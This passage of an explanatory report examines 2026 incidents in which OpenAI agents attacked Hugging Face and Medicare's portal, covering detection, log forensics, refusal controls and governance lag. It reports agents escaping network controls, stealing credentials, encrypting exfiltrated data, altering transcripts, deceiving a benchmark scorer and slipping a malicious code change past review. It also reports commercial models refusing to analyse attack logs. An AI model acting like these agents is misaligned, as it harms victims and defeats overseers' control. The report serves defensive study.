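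If notification and decision each take the full 30 minutes, an hour passes before the pause. That would have been soon enough in July, when agents spent three days on the internet before they extracted anything from Hugging Face's servers, but it would be too slow for a theft that takes five minutes. A company under attack from someone else's agent can't use the method, because it doesn't have the agent's reasoning text.

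The method also depends on models continuing to write down what they are doing. Mitchell and colleagues cite evidence that reasoning text doesn't always reflect what drove a model's actions. A monitor that relies on explicit statements of intent will miss an agent that acts without stating its intent, so OpenAI is right to have its monitors examine actions too.

### Refusing the request

If a harmful action can finish before anyone reviews it, the remaining option is to refuse it when the agent requests it. Eurasia Review's essay gives the example of a German manufacturer that hires a software vendor to organise a Japanese customer's engineering drawings. The vendor's account properly reads thousands of files overnight, then requests one drawing that belongs to a different customer. A monitor that looks for unusual volume would flag the overnight reading instead of the improper request. A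 file service that checks requests against the limits of the assignment can refuse that one request and let the rest of the work continue, without determining whether the cause was a mistake, a thief or an agent.

A rule like this takes no reviewer's time, however many requests it checks, and it works as fast as the attacker does. But if the service wrongly refuses 0.1% of a million legitimate requests a day, a thousand pieces of work stall, and agents may start looking for other ways to finish them. Someone also has to write down the limits of each assignment, which is the familiar difficulty with least privilege. The essay suggests testing the service with harmless records, some of them outside the supplier's assignment. The customer uses the service's own logs to check whether the supplier can finish the permitted work without undue delay and whether the service refuses every other request.

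In Microsoft's case, the most useful thing to refuse would have been the leaked secret. The owner of an exposed secret has to cancel it, because deleting it from the current code leaves it available in earlier versions. Help Net Security describes a test by the security company GitGuardian in which an agent recovered a key that a developer had added in one change and removed in the next. The agent found eight of nine planted credentials and began searching within 6 to 13 seconds, even when its instructions didn't mention credentials. Infobae reports that Microsoft recommends managed identities where services support them, so that developers have no secret to store in the code.

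Refusals can also improve detection. Suppose that in the earlier example the company's services refuse 200 of the million actions, including eight of the ten harmful ones. Reviewing only the refusals would take about 17 hours instead of 84 and raise precision from 1% to 4%. OpenAI is adding tripwires, which work like honeypots and so should also have very few false positives.

On 9 July, OpenAI's network controls blocked an agent's attempt to reach the internet. The agent then found a way out through Artifactory. OpenAI's account doesn't mention any alert about the blocked attempt.

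## Reconstructing what agents did from their logs

After an attack, the victim has to find out which credentials to replace, which data the intruder took and who was responsible. The company that ran the agents has to find out why they attacked and whether any are still doing so. Both have to work from logs, which can be good enough to raise an alert but too incomplete to answer these questions.

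### What makes a log good evidence

A log is complete if it has an entry for every action that matters. Even small gaps matter because investigators need whole chains of actions. If a log loses 5% of actions at random, it contains every step of a ten-step chain only about 60% of the time (0.95^10). In practice, losses tend to come in blocks, for example when a machine crashes, so most chains stay intact and others are lost entirely.

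A log has integrity if nobody has altered, deleted or invented entries. An agent with administrator rights on a machine can usually edit the logs stored there, so a copy that the agent couldn't access is much better evidence.

Investigators also need a common clock. Without one, they may be unable to tell whether an agent used a stolen password before or after another agent posted it.

Investigators need to link each action to an agent, a run and a responsible person. Somebody chose the task and granted the credentials, even if they did not want the agent to take that action.

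Neither company had all of this in July 2026. Hugging Face had precise times but described about 700 agents as a single "agent". OpenAI had the agents' reasoning text, but the transcripts it gave to outside investigators didn't show when each action took place.

### Hugging Face's 17,613 actions

On 27 July, Hugging Face published its timeline of the attack, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026). Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*, quotes the passage that explains where the evidence came from. While shutting the agents out, Hugging Face staff retrieved some of the agents' logs from the hijacked machine at Modal that the agents had used as a base. The staff then matched the commands in those logs with records from Hugging Face's own servers.

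The matching was important because the agents had administrator rights on the hijacked machine and could have changed its logs. Hugging Face's records can confirm an action even if those logs were changed, but there is no second record of anything the agents did only on the hijacked machine.

Hugging Face reports 17,613 recovered actions in about 6,280 clusters of related actions. One person spending five minutes on each would need about 37 working weeks to review the actions individually, or 13 weeks to review the clusters. Hugging Face says that using AI agents for the analysis let it finish in hours what would usually take days.

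The daily counts below come from noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*. The hourly rates follow from the times of the first and last recovered actions, 02:28 UTC on 9 July and 14:14 UTC on 13 July.

| Date | Actions | Actions per hour | Main activity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 July | 3,779 | 175 | Setting up a base outside OpenAI |
| 10 July | 1,135 | 47 | Reconnaissance |
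| 11 July | 7,677 | 320 | Entering Hugging Face's servers and spreading |
| 12 July | 3,892 | 162 | Exploring the internal network and source code |
| 13 July | 1,130 | 79 | Extracting data and cleaning up |
| Total | 17,613 | 163 | |

About 28% of the actions took place before 11 July, when the agents first entered Hugging Face's production systems. Dubach notes that Hugging Face later corrected its wording on this point, because the four and a half days cover the whole recovered campaign, not just the time inside its infrastructure.

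The count for 10 July may be low because the logs missed much of what the agents were doing. Wijk and colleagues, the investigators from METR and Redwood Research, found that posts on the message board at that time were mostly about ways to deceive the benchmark's scorer. Much of that work didn't need to go through the machine at Modal or through Hugging Face, so it would not appear in either log.

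### What "machine speed" means

The attack averaged about 163 actions an hour, or one every 22 seconds, though accounts often say it happened at machine speed. A person could type that fast for a while. Even on 11 July, the average was one action every 11 seconds. Divided among 700 agents, the entire record comes to about 25 actions each. By comparison, the attacker on Amazon's decoy server took 94 actions in 12.7 minutes, nearly three times the attack's overall rate, and CrowdStrike has seen ARTEX exceed 1,500 commands an hour.

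The agents sometimes worked faster than these averages, and the record doesn't include everything they did. Still, the attack's speed seems to have come mainly from persistence. Hugging Face told Fortune (2026) that most of the actions failed. The agents quickly replaced each failed approach, though, and kept going through a weekend. A human team could have tried the same things, but it would have needed several shifts and a lot of patience.

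Most of the 17,613 actions failed, so investigators also have to check more than 8,800 actions, by hand or with software, to establish that they failed. Successful actions can mislead too. Adrien Carreira of Hugging Face told Fortune that every destructive request the agents made to Hugging Face's cloud systems was set to simulate the action instead of carrying it out. In a log that recorded only the name of each request, these simulations would have looked like real attempts at destruction.

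### Models that refuse to read the evidence

Part of the record was unreadable at first because the agents split up and encrypted much of what they sent. According to noze, a plain search of the logs found only a quarter of the secrets that Hugging Face recovered after working out the key. A company that stopped after the plain search might have left the other three-quarters active.

Hugging Face first gave the logs to leading commercial models, which refused to analyze them. Investigators have to submit real attack commands and malicious code, which the providers' safeguards couldn't distinguish from an attack. According to noze, the models were Claude Opus and Fable. Hugging Face switched to the open-weight model GLM-5.2 and ran it on its own hardware, which also kept the stolen credentials in the logs within the company.

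Wijk and colleagues had the same problem while working at OpenAI's offices with OpenAI's own model. OpenAI's cyber classifiers interfered with the analysis until the company switched them off for the investigators. Hugging Face had nobody who could do that during an attack.

Hugging Face rightly says its experience is not an argument against safeguards on commercial models. A model that helps anyone who claims to be investigating an attack will also help attackers who make the same claim. The GTG-1002 spies got past Claude's safeguards by posing as a security firm. Developers can instead verify defenders in advance, and SC Media's *Hugging Face uses GLM 5.2 to investigate AI agent-driven cyberattack* cites OpenAI's Daybreak and Anthropic's Project Glasswing as examples. But a company that applies for access on the day of an attack may get an answer too late, so Hugging Face advises defenders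 to have their own model tested and ready.

An open-weight model is usually weaker than the best commercial ones. This matters less for decoding, because a wrong key produces gibberish instead of readable commands, so failures are easy to spot. It matters more for separating real damage from decoy activity, which Hugging Face also did in its analysis.

### What others found in public

Hugging Face retrieved only some of the agents' logs, so it could not have recovered everything. Two outside investigations indicate roughly how much it missed.

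In September, Swarm traces' *Revealing the details of how OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face* described almost a million links that the agents had created on a public link-shortening service, each holding a fragment of code or data. The team reassembled more than 80,000 payloads from these fragments. That total isn't directly comparable with 17,613, because a payload may be a copy of another or may never have run, and some concerned OpenAI's systems instead of Hugging Face's.

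Hugging Face told the team that it had not known of this list of links but already had the payloads from other sources. If so, its records are probably missing few payloads, since an independent search found nothing new. However, outsiders have only Hugging Face's statement as evidence of the overlap, and the links had remained public for more than two months.

A smaller collection provides a better check on the timing. In SC Media's *Dead drops in public*, a sponsored article, the security company HiddenLayer describes two public repositories where agents had stored tools and stolen files. Its monitoring system catalogued 544 objects and retrieved 510 of them. They cover less than nine hours of a campaign that lasted about 108 hours, and the last upload was at 01:38 on 12 July. Wijk and colleagues, working from different records, OpenAI's transcripts, found that a large share of the agents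 stopped at about 01:30 that night, close to the time of the last upload.

### Six days at OpenAI

Wijk and colleagues could read the agents' reasoning text, but at first they had only a small part of it. OpenAI gave them about 80 transcripts and then roughly 200 more, selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. To see how much was missing, the researchers picked 100 random messages from the board and looked for the agents that had written them. Fifteen of the messages were about Hugging Face, and the researchers could trace three of those. OpenAI repeated the test on a larger sample and estimated that the transcripts covered about 30% of the relevant activity.

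On the third visit, OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts, some of which the investigators already had. This time, the investigators traced 93 of 100 random messages to the exact action that wrote them, and six more to a probable author. Counting all 99 as successes, the 95% confidence interval is about 94.5% to just under 100%. The investigators concluded that they had transcripts from the agents responsible for well over 95% of the board's activity, but that these transcripts recorded only a little over 90% of the activity because many had pieces missing.

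This is an unusually good test of completeness, but it starts from messages on the main board, so it provides little evidence about agents that never wrote there.

Wijk and colleagues had much less evidence from before 7 July. OpenAI erased the earlier message board when it rebuilt the Artifactory package repository, and the researchers saw only one transcript from that period. A company that has just found an intruder wants to wipe the affected machine quickly, but wiping it without first making a copy destroys the evidence of what else the intruder did.

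The surviving records are not fully reliable. Agents had altered parts of about 7% of the transcripts, though every case the investigators found was a small test. OpenAI didn't copy the message board until 20 July, after agents had gained administrator access to the systems that stored it. Wijk and colleagues think it unlikely that agents changed the board's contents, but they can't rule it out.

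### Rebuilding the clock

The transcripts showed roughly when each run had started and ended, but not when each action took place. Wijk and colleagues estimated these times from moments when an agent happened to see the real time, for instance by asking its computer for the date. Suppose an agent saw the time *t*₁ at step *n*₁ of its transcript and *t*₂ at step *n*₂. The estimated time of a step *n* between them is

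*t* = *t*₁ + (*t*₂ − *t*₁) × (*n* − *n*₁) / (*n*₂ − *n*₁)

If an agent saw 14:00 at step 40 and 14:10 at step 60, the method puts step 50 at 14:05. It assumes that all steps take the same amount of time, so a slow download between steps 40 and 50 would make the estimate too early.

To test the method, the investigators hid known times and estimated them from their neighbours. Across about 139,000 cases, the median error was 12 seconds and 99.8% of the estimates were within five minutes. The worst was about nine hours off. Known times tend to occur close together, so the test is less informative about long stretches without any. The estimates are precise enough to show that the attack spread in the hours after one agent's discovery, but often not to show which of two agents acted first when their messages are seconds apart.

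### How far to trust AI investigators

Most of the transcripts were many millions of tokens long. Even at one million tokens each, reading 1,300 of them would take one person about 32 years of full-time work. Wijk and colleagues therefore gave most of the reading to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, using about $400,000 of model credits, or roughly $300 per transcript. OpenAI provided the credits for free and raised the investigators' limit from 40 million to 400 million tokens a minute. If the transcripts averaged five million tokens, the higher limit cut each of the twelve passes the investigators needed through the full set from 2.7 hours to 16 minutes.

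The AI analysts produced well over a thousand pages, which were hard to check. One analyst missed a large amount of data while preparing a chart. Another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. The analysts also tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they were reading about. One agent submitted a malicious change to Hugging Face's code under a bland description, and the analyst describing this did not make clear that it was deceptive. A second analyst then suggested that the first might have made the incident sound too serious.

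Sol had also taken part in the attack. The investigators saw no sign that it lied to protect other agents, but they are not confident they would have noticed.

The analysts missed some facts that others later established. In the first set of transcripts, they identified who wrote three of the 15 messages about Hugging Face. OpenAI then searched the same transcripts more carefully and identified who wrote six, so the analysts had missed half of those that could be traced. Their first search for deception overlooked the altered transcripts. A later search designed to find them still missed several cases that the investigators knew about, so the true share is probably above 7%.

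The final tracing of messages went much better, perhaps because the investigators had improved their method and because who wrote a message is a matter of fact. The analysts were weakest at deciding whether an agent was being deceptive, which requires judgement. These tests were small and unplanned. A proper test would use transcripts in which people already know every harmful action, and count both the actions the analysts miss and those they invent.

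Wijk and colleagues say that a human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of these errors, but that they could not have done the work in six days without AI. Both claims are probably true, so their results are more reliable about what the agents did than about why they did it.

### Why attribution took until 20 July

When Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July, it knew that an AI agent system had carried it out, but not whose system it was or whether the model was a commercial one with its safeguards defeated or an open-weight one.

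Hugging Face's evidence led back to the hijacked machine at Modal, which belonged to neither Hugging Face nor OpenAI. To trace the attack further, Hugging Face would have needed records of who had connected to that machine, which belong to Modal or its customer. OpenAI had the transcripts that named Hugging Face as the target, but nobody there was reading them before the alert of 19 July.

The Hugging Face credentials that OpenAI reported on 20 July linked the two companies' records. Willison recounts that OpenAI learned of its role only from the reply to that report, seven days after Hugging Face had locked the agents out.

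A credential is a good way to link two records because it is normally a long random string that unrelated records won't share by chance. But having a credential proves little if it was public, as the first 14 in this case were. A secret taken from inside Hugging Face's servers would be far stronger evidence. The later evidence removes any reasonable doubt. For example, OpenAI's transcripts show agents finding their Hugging Face credentials invalid on 13 July, the day Hugging Face says it cut them off.

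Victims could start this comparison themselves. Hugging Face could have asked AI companies on 13 July to search their transcripts for the stolen credentials. Sending live credentials to several companies would be dangerous, but Hugging Face could have cancelled them first or sent only their fingerprints.

The technical history of the intrusion still comes largely from the two companies' own accounts. Wijk and colleagues relied on those accounts for the steps inside Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI hired CrowdStrike to validate the key findings of its reconstruction.

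### Better records and their costs

Operators can make it harder to change a log unnoticed. A tamper-evident log gives each entry a fingerprint that depends on the entry and on the previous fingerprint:

*h*ₙ = H(*h*ₙ₋₁, *e*ₙ)

Here *e*ₙ is the *n*th entry and H is a hash function, which turns any text into a short string that is practically impossible to obtain from a different text. If someone alters entry 500, every fingerprint from that entry on changes. An investigator with a trusted copy of the latest fingerprint can recalculate the chain and check whether the result matches.

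An agent that controls the logging machine can change entries and recalculate the hash chain to match, so the trusted copy has to be kept somewhere else. If the machine sends out a fingerprint of the chain every ten minutes, the agent can rewrite at most the last ten minutes of entries without leaving a mismatch. Even an intact chain doesn't show that entries were true when written or that every action was logged.

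Storage is a minor cost compared with reading the transcripts. A common hash function produces 32 bytes per entry, so hashing a million entries a day adds 32 megabytes. All 1,300 transcripts, at five million tokens each and about four bytes per token, would take up 26 gigabytes, which fits on a cheap memory stick. Logs of a whole company's machines and network traffic are much larger.

Privacy is a better reason to delete transcripts. A customer's transcripts may contain private letters, contracts and passwords, and an archive of them would attract thieves. But Wijk and colleagues began work on 29 July, eleven weeks after OpenAI's agents started their first message board on 12 May. If OpenAI had deleted all transcripts after 30 days, the record of how the behaviour began would have been lost. An operator could keep fingerprints of the transcripts it deletes, which would let it check that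 a surviving copy is genuine but not recover a transcript if no copy survives.

Giving each run its own credential would fix another weakness of the July records. OpenAI's agents shared one credential, so Artifactory couldn't distinguish between them, and they signed their messages with names they had chosen themselves. With separate credentials, investigators could have looked up which agent wrote a message instead of using AI to search 1,300 transcripts. But the operator would have to issue and cancel tens of thousands of credentials, any of which could be stolen. Separate credentials also wouldn't identify an agent once it used stolen ones, because the logs would then show the account of the person it stole from.

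Run-level provenance extends the idea to other companies' systems. The operator's network could attach a signed label to every outgoing request, identifying the operator and the run. A victim could then report the label and ask the operator to stop the run. To protect customers, the label should be a random number that only the operator can connect to a person, and it should change with every run so that websites can't use it to track someone. Labels would work well for agents that stray in ordinary use. They would not have identified OpenAI's agents to Hugging Face, because its servers received requests from the machine at Modal. Modal's customer, however, might have seen the labels on requests coming into that machine.

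Better records don't help outsiders who aren't allowed to see them. Hugging Face asked the Swarm traces team to remove user names and details of its infrastructure from the published data, which is reasonable because attackers could use both. OpenAI limited Wijk and colleagues to 30 verbatim excerpts of the agents' reasoning text, citing its intellectual property, although their private report to the company contained more than 100. It also removed part of their method for estimating how much activity was missing from the transcripts, so readers can't repeat the estimate.

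## Whether governance keeps pace with capability

After the July attack, OpenAI largely decided for itself which transcripts to keep, who could read them and how much outsiders could publish. A law could take some of these decisions away from the company. But legislators usually need years to pass a law and bring it into force, while agents improve within months.

### The parts of governance lag

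Governance lag is the time between the appearance of a capability and the point at which a rule or safeguard suited to it takes effect. Someone has to notice the capability, someone has to write a rule for it, the rule has to come into force, and an authority has to start enforcing it. If these steps take *N*, *W*, *F* and *E* months, the whole lag is

*L* = *N* + *W* + *F* + *E*

The EU's rules for providers of general-purpose models, such as the ones behind ChatGPT and Claude, show how these delays add up. The EU adopted its AI Act in June 2024. According to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), these providers' duties began on 2 August 2025, but the European Commission could not fine them until 2 August 2026. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the Commission's AI Office sent its first formal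 requests on 24 August 2026. So *F* was almost 14 months and *E* almost 13, although the office used its new powers within about three weeks of getting them.

Each part of the lag needs its own remedy. AISI's tests help governments notice a capability sooner, but they don't help a regulator that cannot yet fine anyone. Rules can also come before the capability they cover. Laws against breaking into computers are decades older than AI agents, and some companies wrote safety thresholds before they had a model that reached them. Such early rules may fit badly, because the people who wrote them had to guess what the technology would be like.

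### Sixteen months, or 3.4 doublings

The AI Act places its strictest duties on systems it classes as high-risk, and most of these duties were due to start on 2 August 2026. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* gives 27 July as the date the law took effect, six days before the old deadline. Stand-alone high-risk systems now have until 2 December 2027, a delay of 16 months.

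AISI's estimate that the time horizon for hacking tasks doubles every 4.7 months gives a sense of how much could change in that time:

16 / 4.7 ≈ 3.4 doublings, and 2^3.4 ≈ 10.6

At that rate, an agent's horizon would grow from 16 minutes to almost three hours during the delay. If it doubled every 8 months, as AISI earlier estimated, it would double only twice, to about one hour. Both figures are extrapolations, since AISI can no longer measure the horizons of the best models.

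Risk can rise more slowly or more quickly than the length of the tasks an agent can complete. Suppose a firm expects to lose £7,000 a year to intruders with stolen passwords and £3,000 to intruders who need hours of skilled work. If agents that can complete tasks ten times as long triple the second loss and leave the first unchanged, the total rises from £10,000 to £16,000, or by 60%. Risk could rise faster than task length if an agent can already manage all but the last step of an attack. The attacker may gain nothing until a small improvement lets the agent finish, which could give the attacker access to the whole network.

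The postponed duties would also probably have done little about hacking, because most of them depend on what a system is for. According to Legal 500, the stand-alone category covers areas including recruitment, credit checks, insurance pricing, education, critical infrastructure and law enforcement. It includes an agent that ranks job applicants but not a far more powerful coding agent with administrator rights over a company's cloud account.

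This matters most for records. The Act requires high-risk systems to log events automatically and companies to keep the logs for at least six months. That would have covered the eleven weeks before the METR and Redwood investigators started work. Operators of most coding agents will have no such duty even in 2028. Even agents in a listed area may be exempt, because the Act covers systems on the market before the new date only if their design changes significantly afterwards. The exemption ends in August 2030 for systems intended for public authorities, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026).

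The delay also had a practical reason. The technical standards that tell companies how to comply were late, and so were some of the national authorities meant to enforce the duties. If the duties had started on time, companies would have had to guess how to comply. The 16 months therefore reflect how slowly the EU writes detailed rules more than how far agents' hacking skills have outpaced the law. The rules for general-purpose models, whose enforcement the Omnibus did not postpone, are more relevant to that gap.

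### Company thresholds

Companies can act faster than legislators, and their rules can cover models not known outside the company. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy for dangerous capabilities, has two cyber thresholds. A model is High if it removes a bottleneck to large-scale attacks, for instance by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets. It is Critical if it can develop zero-day exploits for many hardened real-world systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a broad goal. OpenAI must have safeguards before it releases a High model, and also during development if the model is Critical.

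OpenAI first treated a launch as High on 5 February 2026, with GPT-5.3-Codex, and its system card describes this as a precaution. On 7 August it said it could not rule out that GPT-6 Astra was Critical, and on 1 September it confirmed the classification. Two days later it began to release the model, reserving the full cyber capabilities for a small group of testers. OpenAI had written its rule before the capability arrived, and the rule affected the product. But less than seven months passed between its first High launch and its first Critical model, which left little time to learn how well the safeguards for High models worked.

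Astra was the first model that OpenAI classed as Critical, so the company's framework apparently did not require the stricter development safeguards for the research prototype and GPT-5.6 Sol, which broke into Hugging Face in July. A threshold based on capability alone does not account for how willing a model is to leave its authorised scope or how well its sandbox holds. Woodward and Rogoyski similarly argue that regulators pay too much attention to release terms and too little to how companies deploy and contain their models. Axios reported in August that OpenAI would rewrite its safety rules.

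Companies can also relax their rules quickly. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy once committed the company to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. A new version, in effect since 24 February 2026, relies more on published plans and risk reports. Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

This condition requires a pause only from a company that is clearly ahead. One argument for it is that a company that pauses alone may only hand the lead to a less careful rival. But if three companies at about the same level all adopt the condition, none of them has to pause, however poor their safeguards are. Companies also often disagree about which of them is clearly ahead.

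### The pauses of 2026

Anthropic and OpenAI both paused some of their work later that year anyway.

| Company | What it held back | When it became known |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Reinforcement learning to prepare its latest models for release, for two weeks | 18 August |
| OpenAI | Its largest planned reinforcement learning run, until 28 August | 18 August |
| Anthropic | External cyber evaluations, and for several weeks its riskier training environments | 31 August |
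| OpenAI | Other training, testing and tool use of its most capable models | By 25 September |
| OpenAI | The October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | 28 September |

The first of these announcements came 29 days after OpenAI learned that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, faster than a legislature could have written a suitable rule. The last concerned GPT-6.1 Astra. Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported that OpenAI shelved the model's planned release because it did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. That reason concerns the model's propensity rather than its capability, and the Preparedness Framework's cyber thresholds don't measure propensity.

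These pauses are better evidence that companies can respond to incidents than that they can prevent them. OpenAI's August pause followed the July attack. Its September pause came after an agent got past a network filter during training and consulted an outside chatbot, according to the Press Trust of India. OpenAI also decides for itself when to resume. It says it will do so once it is confident that it has additional safeguards, but outsiders have no agreed test for that. By December, AISI had tested a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, so the problem with GPT-6.1 had not held up development for long.

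### Reporting, audits and internal models

The AI Act requires providers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess the risks, protect the models and report serious incidents. A voluntary code of practice explains how to comply. Under the code, a provider that learns its model was involved in a serious cybersecurity breach has five days to send the AI Office a first report. Providers may comply in another way, but they must show that it works.

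The AI Office has the power to request access to models but little capacity to examine them. Its evaluation unit has 36 staff, according to Stan (2026) in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, reports that in November the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more details about their incidents, including how many there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. In an open letter that Uuk summarises, signatories including several campaign groups complain that the most demanding duties rest on what providers declare about themselves. They want the EU to verify those declarations and to follow its questions with evaluations, fines and, if necessary, removal from the market.

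The biggest uncertainty in the EU rules is how they apply to a company's internal use of its own models. The Act generally excludes research, testing and development before a model reaches the market. OpenAI never meant to release the prototype that led the attack on Hugging Face, so the company could argue that the Act didn't cover that model. That argument is much weaker for GPT-5.6 Sol, which customers were already using.

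California's frontier AI law, in force since January 2026, deals with internal use more directly. Large developers must summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models and send the summaries to the state. They must also report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. But the law defines these incidents mostly in terms of deaths, injuries and catastrophic risks, so an agent's theft of a private file might not count. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, allows only 72 hours to report an incident.

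The most prominent federal agreement is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump signed on 29 September with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. It covers internal controls, a board committee and an external auditor. An auditor with regular access could do more than the METR and Redwood investigators, who depended on the records and terms OpenAI offered. But the accord is voluntary and cannot be enforced in court, so a company could ignore audit findings it dislikes.

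### Guidance that arrived in time

Official guidance is quicker to write than law, and much of it was available before the summer's incidents. In May 2026, the Australian government's Protective Security Policy Framework *Policy Advisory* warned agencies that frontier AI makes known flaws, old systems and poor security habits more dangerous. It also told them that they did not need the most advanced models to protect themselves, according to iTnews' *Gov urges agencies to fix security basics before buying into frontier AI*. That month, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026), the country's cyber intelligence agency, warned that AI systems open new routes for attack when they have too much access, rely on untrusted inputs or act automatically without adequate safeguards.

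A month later, the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes countries (Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the UK and the US) published joint advice. Cyber Daily lists five actions: reduce the attack surface, patch faster, deal with outdated systems, tighten control over accounts, and rehearse the response to a breach. The agencies could publish this so quickly because little of it is new. The advice also stays useful as attackers become more capable, since removing an unused connection helps against any of them.

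Advice for the companies that run agents is less settled. In February, NIST was still asking industry how to identify agents. The *Singapore Consensus*, by Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026), sets out ten principles for managing agents, including least privilege, traceable identity, auditability and the ability to interrupt an agent. More than 100 people from 13 countries contributed to the report. It describes governance for agents as "only just beginning to emerge", and finds that methods for systems of many agents are still at the research stage.

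Yet Bengio and colleagues also say that existing methods could have prevented many recent incidents, and that developers lack the incentives to use them. OpenAI's shared credential is an example. It let tens of thousands of agents with unrelated tasks write to the same repository, which violates the old principle of least privilege. The company was slow to adopt a known practice, and faster research would not have shortened that delay.

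### The Medicare portal

Another incident from the summer shows what a duty to notify could change. On 19 June 2026, between about 4 and 5 a.m. Australian time, an internal OpenAI agent without the usual safeguards was researching public spending on medicine. (Some reports give 18 June, the date in the US at the time.) After failing to get non-public data from a health research institute, it turned to a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), the agent found a way to run commands on the server without an account or password. It read parts of the program's files and settings, listed files, and created a small test file.

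An OpenAI agent that hacked Australia's Medicare web portal did little harm. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that it obtained aggregate health statistics and internal file names, and that OpenAI found no evidence it had seen patient records. But the Australian government learned of the hack only from OpenAI. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said investigators would also ask why government systems had failed to notice it, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026).

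OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, after reviewing what it called "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". On 10 September it emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, offering a briefing and supporting evidence. But the email described a "security vulnerability" and went to an inbox for tips from the public. Staff first saw it almost 36 hours later, and it took nine days to reach the Prime Minister's office and the national cybersecurity coordinator.

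| Interval | Length | What could shorten it |
|---|---|---|
| From the intrusion to OpenAI's internal record | Up to 54 days | Monitoring of internal agents |
| From the record to the email | At least 29 days | A deadline for notification |
| From the email to the Prime Minister's office | 9 days | A single official recipient and faster checks |

A deadline that starts when a company becomes aware of an incident would have shortened only the second interval. The EU code's five days would have expired by 17 August and California's 15 days by 27 August. New York's 72-hour limit would have expired by 15 August, which could still have left up to 57 days between the intrusion and a report. None of these rules was written for a minor breach in Australia, and all three require companies to report to a regulator or another official body rather than to the victim.

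Deadlines of this kind also favour companies that don't look for incidents. OpenAI discovered the incident because it searched old runs after the attack on Hugging Face. If it had not searched, no deadline would have started. A notification rule therefore works much better alongside a duty to monitor internal agents and keep their transcripts long enough to search them.

The government was responsible for the third interval. In 2024, the national auditor had found that Services Australia's arrangements for managing cyber incidents were only "partly effective", according to GovTech Review's *Some agencies unprepared for a significant cyber incident* (2024). OpenAI could also have chosen a better way to inform the government. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had met the deputy prime minister about a week before the government was formally informed, according to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce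 mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*.

On 10 November, Australia accepted all 18 recommendations of a rapid review. The recommendations are more tentative than news reports of compulsory incident reporting suggested. One, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026), is that the government "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting". EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) notes that the published review creates no duty and sets no start date. Albanese went further, promising binding rules and a regulator that could impose significant penalties. The government plans to introduce the bill in 2027, according to The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*. OpenAI and Anthropic acknowledged to Australia's parliament that, for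 now, they can decide for themselves whether to report incidents. Both said they would welcome a law.

Two of the recommendations could work against each other. One would protect companies that promptly disclose incidents and near misses. The other would explore a criminal offence for a developer that fails to take reasonable steps to prevent its model from doing harm. A company that fears prosecution has a reason not to search its old runs for incidents. The protection would have to be clear enough that a company's lawyers advise it to search and report, but not so broad that reporting excuses any amount of carelessness.

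### The claim that capability outpaces governance

People who say that governance is falling behind usually have something like this in mind:

1. Agents' cyber capability changes substantially within months.
2. Binding rules suited to it usually take years.
3. In the meantime, older laws, company safeguards and official advice leave serious risks uncontrolled.
4. Earlier rules would have reduced those risks by more than they cost.
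5. So the lag does avoidable harm.

AISI's ranges and the short time between OpenAI's High and Critical models are strong evidence for the first premise. The EU's rules and Australia's plans support the second, but governments can act faster when they already have the legal power. In June 2026, the US government took one company's most advanced models off the market almost at once. The Department of Commerce told Anthropic to obtain a licence before providing its two most advanced models to any foreign person. Woodward and Rogoyski recount that Anthropic disabled the models for everybody because it could not quickly tell foreign users from American ones.

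The truth of the third premise depends on who wanted the attack. If a criminal sends an agent to steal data, ordinary computer-crime law applies to him. South Korean police, for example, arrested suspects over attacks with the hacking tool ARTEX. Such cases need investigators and international cooperation more than they need a new offence.

The law is much less certain when nobody intended the attack. Computer-crime offences usually require a person to have intended or known about the unauthorised access, and OpenAI says the Medicare incident was unintentional. HeadTopics reports that the agent broke no current law. That may be right, but the police told a parliamentary inquiry that they had not opened an investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime.

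Civil liability, which makes people pay for harm they carelessly cause, may fill part of the gap. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria et al., 2026) explains that people's liability for the failure of an agent or machine they use depends on whether they could foresee the risk and took suitable precautions. Agents choose their own way to a goal, so a court may find that nobody could have foreseen a particular action. But risks become easier to foresee with experience. An OpenAI team saw agents misusing the package repository in May, and after July no frontier developer could plausibly say it had never imagined its agents attacking another company.

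Reed and colleagues also worry that responsibility becomes unclear when one company trains a model, another adapts it and a third uses it, because none of them knows the whole system. This is a serious problem for a bank that buys an agent from a software firm that built it on someone else's model. It wasn't a problem in the Medicare or Hugging Face incidents, because OpenAI trained the models, built the environment and ran the agents, so it was clear which company to hold responsible.

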